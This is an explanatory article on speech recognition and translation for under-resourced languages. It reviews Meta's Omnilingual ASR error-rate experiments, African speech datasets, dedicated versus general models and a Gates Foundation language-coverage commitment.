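Many languages have little written text but plenty of speakers, so recordings can fill some of the gap. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recogniser from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. It first learns from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, then needs a much smaller set of transcribed recordings to learn how each language is written.

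The project also paid native speakers, through local organisations, to record and transcribe their languages. This added more than 300 languages, with about ten hours of recordings each. To measure how much the recordings helped, Keren and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, one with the new recordings and one without. They tested both on recordings from the new collections that neither had trained on. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters per hundred.

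| | Without the new recordings | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Languages new to the system: error rate | 47.0 | 22.6 |
| Five-letter words with no mistake (estimate) | 4% | 28% |
| 13 languages already covered: error rate | 39.5 | 11.5 |
| Five-letter words with no mistake (estimate) | 8% | 54% |

The estimates assume that mistakes fall at random, so the chance that a five-letter word is entirely correct is (1 − error rate)⁵. For an error rate of 22.6%, that is 0.774⁵, or 0.28. Real mistakes cluster, so somewhat more words would be correct. In a dictated message of 20 such words, the number of correct words would rise from about one to five or six for a speaker of a new language, which is still not a usable transcript. For a speaker of one of the 13 languages, it would rise from one or two to eleven.

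The result for the 13 languages is more interesting because the system already had recordings of them, though mostly of people reading aloud in quiet conditions. The new recordings contained background noise, varied speakers and spontaneous talk. Ten more hours of everyday speech therefore produced a gain that the existing recordings had not. Part of that gain may be specific to this collection, since the test recordings came from it too.

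Another experiment shows that a model trained on a narrow range of recordings can do much worse on other speech. The Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) recordings cover more than a thousand languages but are mainly religious readings. Keren and colleagues trained one model only on these and another on all their sources. On Common Voice, a collection recorded by volunteers, the MMS-only model had an error rate of 43.4%, compared with 19.6% for the other. On FLEURS, a set of read sentences, the rates were 35.7% and 12.0%. The MMS-only model was trained on recordings in every language tested, so missing languages can't explain its higher error rates. The full set also has more hours of speech, so some of the difference comes from quantity rather than variety.

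Published error rates for small languages need the same caution. The system got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 841 of the 881 languages with 10 to 50 hours of transcribed speech, but in only 195 of the 546 languages with less than 10 hours. Many of the good scores probably measure accuracy on scripture read aloud, so ten hours of recordings may not be enough to get similar results on everyday speech.

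The model can also attempt a language for which it has no transcribed training data. Keren and colleagues left 32 languages, including German, out of that data. Without help, the model wrote *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as *vas komt als nekstes*, which has the right sounds but the wrong spelling. When users supplied ten recordings with transcripts, the average error rate across the 32 languages was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. So knowledge of sounds transfers well between languages, but a model needs examples from a language to learn its spelling.

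Results in West Africa are less encouraging. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) found high error rates in multilingual models that had never trained on Bambara, the main language of Mali, and concluded that training on many languages doesn't make a model work well on one it hasn't seen. Even a very small amount of Bambara in the training data improved results sharply. The best system, from Djelia, which builds models specifically for Bambara, still got 47.5% of words wrong, though only 13.6% of characters.

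Researchers are now collecting more natural African speech. In the WAXAL collection, speakers of 19 languages describe pictures in their own words, and *WaxalNet* (2026) has released more than 100 speech recognisers trained on it. Better collections alone do not determine how well a system works. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) compared recognisers on read and spontaneous African speech, and some did better on spontaneous speech in Swahili and Kinyarwanda, although it is normally harder to recognise. The paper suggests that high scores may reflect what was in a model's training data.

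### One model per language, or one for all?

The most direct way to test whether sharing a model hurts a language is to train a dedicated one. For each of 11 languages with 5 to 10 hours of transcribed speech, Keren and colleagues gave a copy of the general recogniser extra training in that language alone. The general recogniser had already been trained on the same recordings, so the dedicated models had no new data.

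At the smallest size, 300 million parameters, all 11 dedicated models beat the general one. Errors fell from 10.4% to 2.9% in Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, and from 19.2% to 5.5% in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, but only from 33.5% to 32.5% in Eloyi, a Nigerian language. The general model must have been losing accuracy in most of these languages because it had to cover others too. Its 7-billion-parameter version, which also has a stronger decoder, beat the small dedicated models in 5 of the 11 languages. This is consistent with the ATLAS finding that interference between languages shrinks as models grow.

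These dedicated models all started from the general one, so their results don't count against building general models. The same seems to be true for text. The Māori and Chichewa models that Zamir and colleagues built also started from a multilingual model. Alastruey and colleagues trained plain Llama 3 on their 25 difficult languages and let it look up similar translations, but this did not make up for its narrower initial range of languages. It still did worse than the Omnilingual model did without the extra training or the lookup.

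Specialising in a task can matter as much as specialising in a language. The 1-billion-parameter Omnilingual translation model averaged 33.5 on BOUQuET, while a general Llama 3 model 70 times its size averaged 32.9. That is a large practical gain for people who need translation on a cheap computer. But the comparison included only models with public parameters, so it doesn't show that a small translation model can match the leading commercial chatbots.

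Chatbots can use one large model, a regional model or a model for each language. Koyejo said that nobody knows which approach is most promising and that it depends on the purpose. A company may prefer one model because it is easier to maintain, while a community whose language is dying out may have good reason to want its own.

### Communities and funders

Outside Meta, networks such as Masakhane, whose members build datasets and tools for African languages, do much of the work. The effect of their work is hard to isolate because several models usually use a new dataset at once, and other improvements happen at the same time.

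Large projects still rely mostly on paid contractors. Community volunteers completed the translations for 18 of the 275 languages in BOUQuET. Some of the money paid to contractors was poorly spent. Firms that worked only from English delivered worse translations at higher cost and left much of the work undone. Translating from Spanish, French, Swahili or Indonesian went better. Alastruey and colleagues explain that the people who speak a small language best are often older and know the national language, while those who know English tend to be younger and speak the small language less well.

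By September 2026, about sixty organisations had signed the Gates Foundation's joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, along with the World Bank, UNICEF, the British foreign ministry, India's Bhashini project and Masakhane. Meta, which built the translators and speech recognisers with the widest coverage, is not among them. The signatories aim to let an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. In the first year, they intend to build open datasets, measure progress, turn data into working tools and protect speakers' privacy and consent.

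The document names no sums of money, no languages and no pledge by any individual signatory. It also doesn't define what being able to use a tool means, and Omnilingual MT suggests that a system can cover a language long before it is very useful in it. The goal is measured in people rather than languages. Alastruey and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the world's people speak one of the 200 largest languages as a first or second language. The signatories could therefore come close to their target by supporting a few hundred languages, without improving anything for thousands of others.
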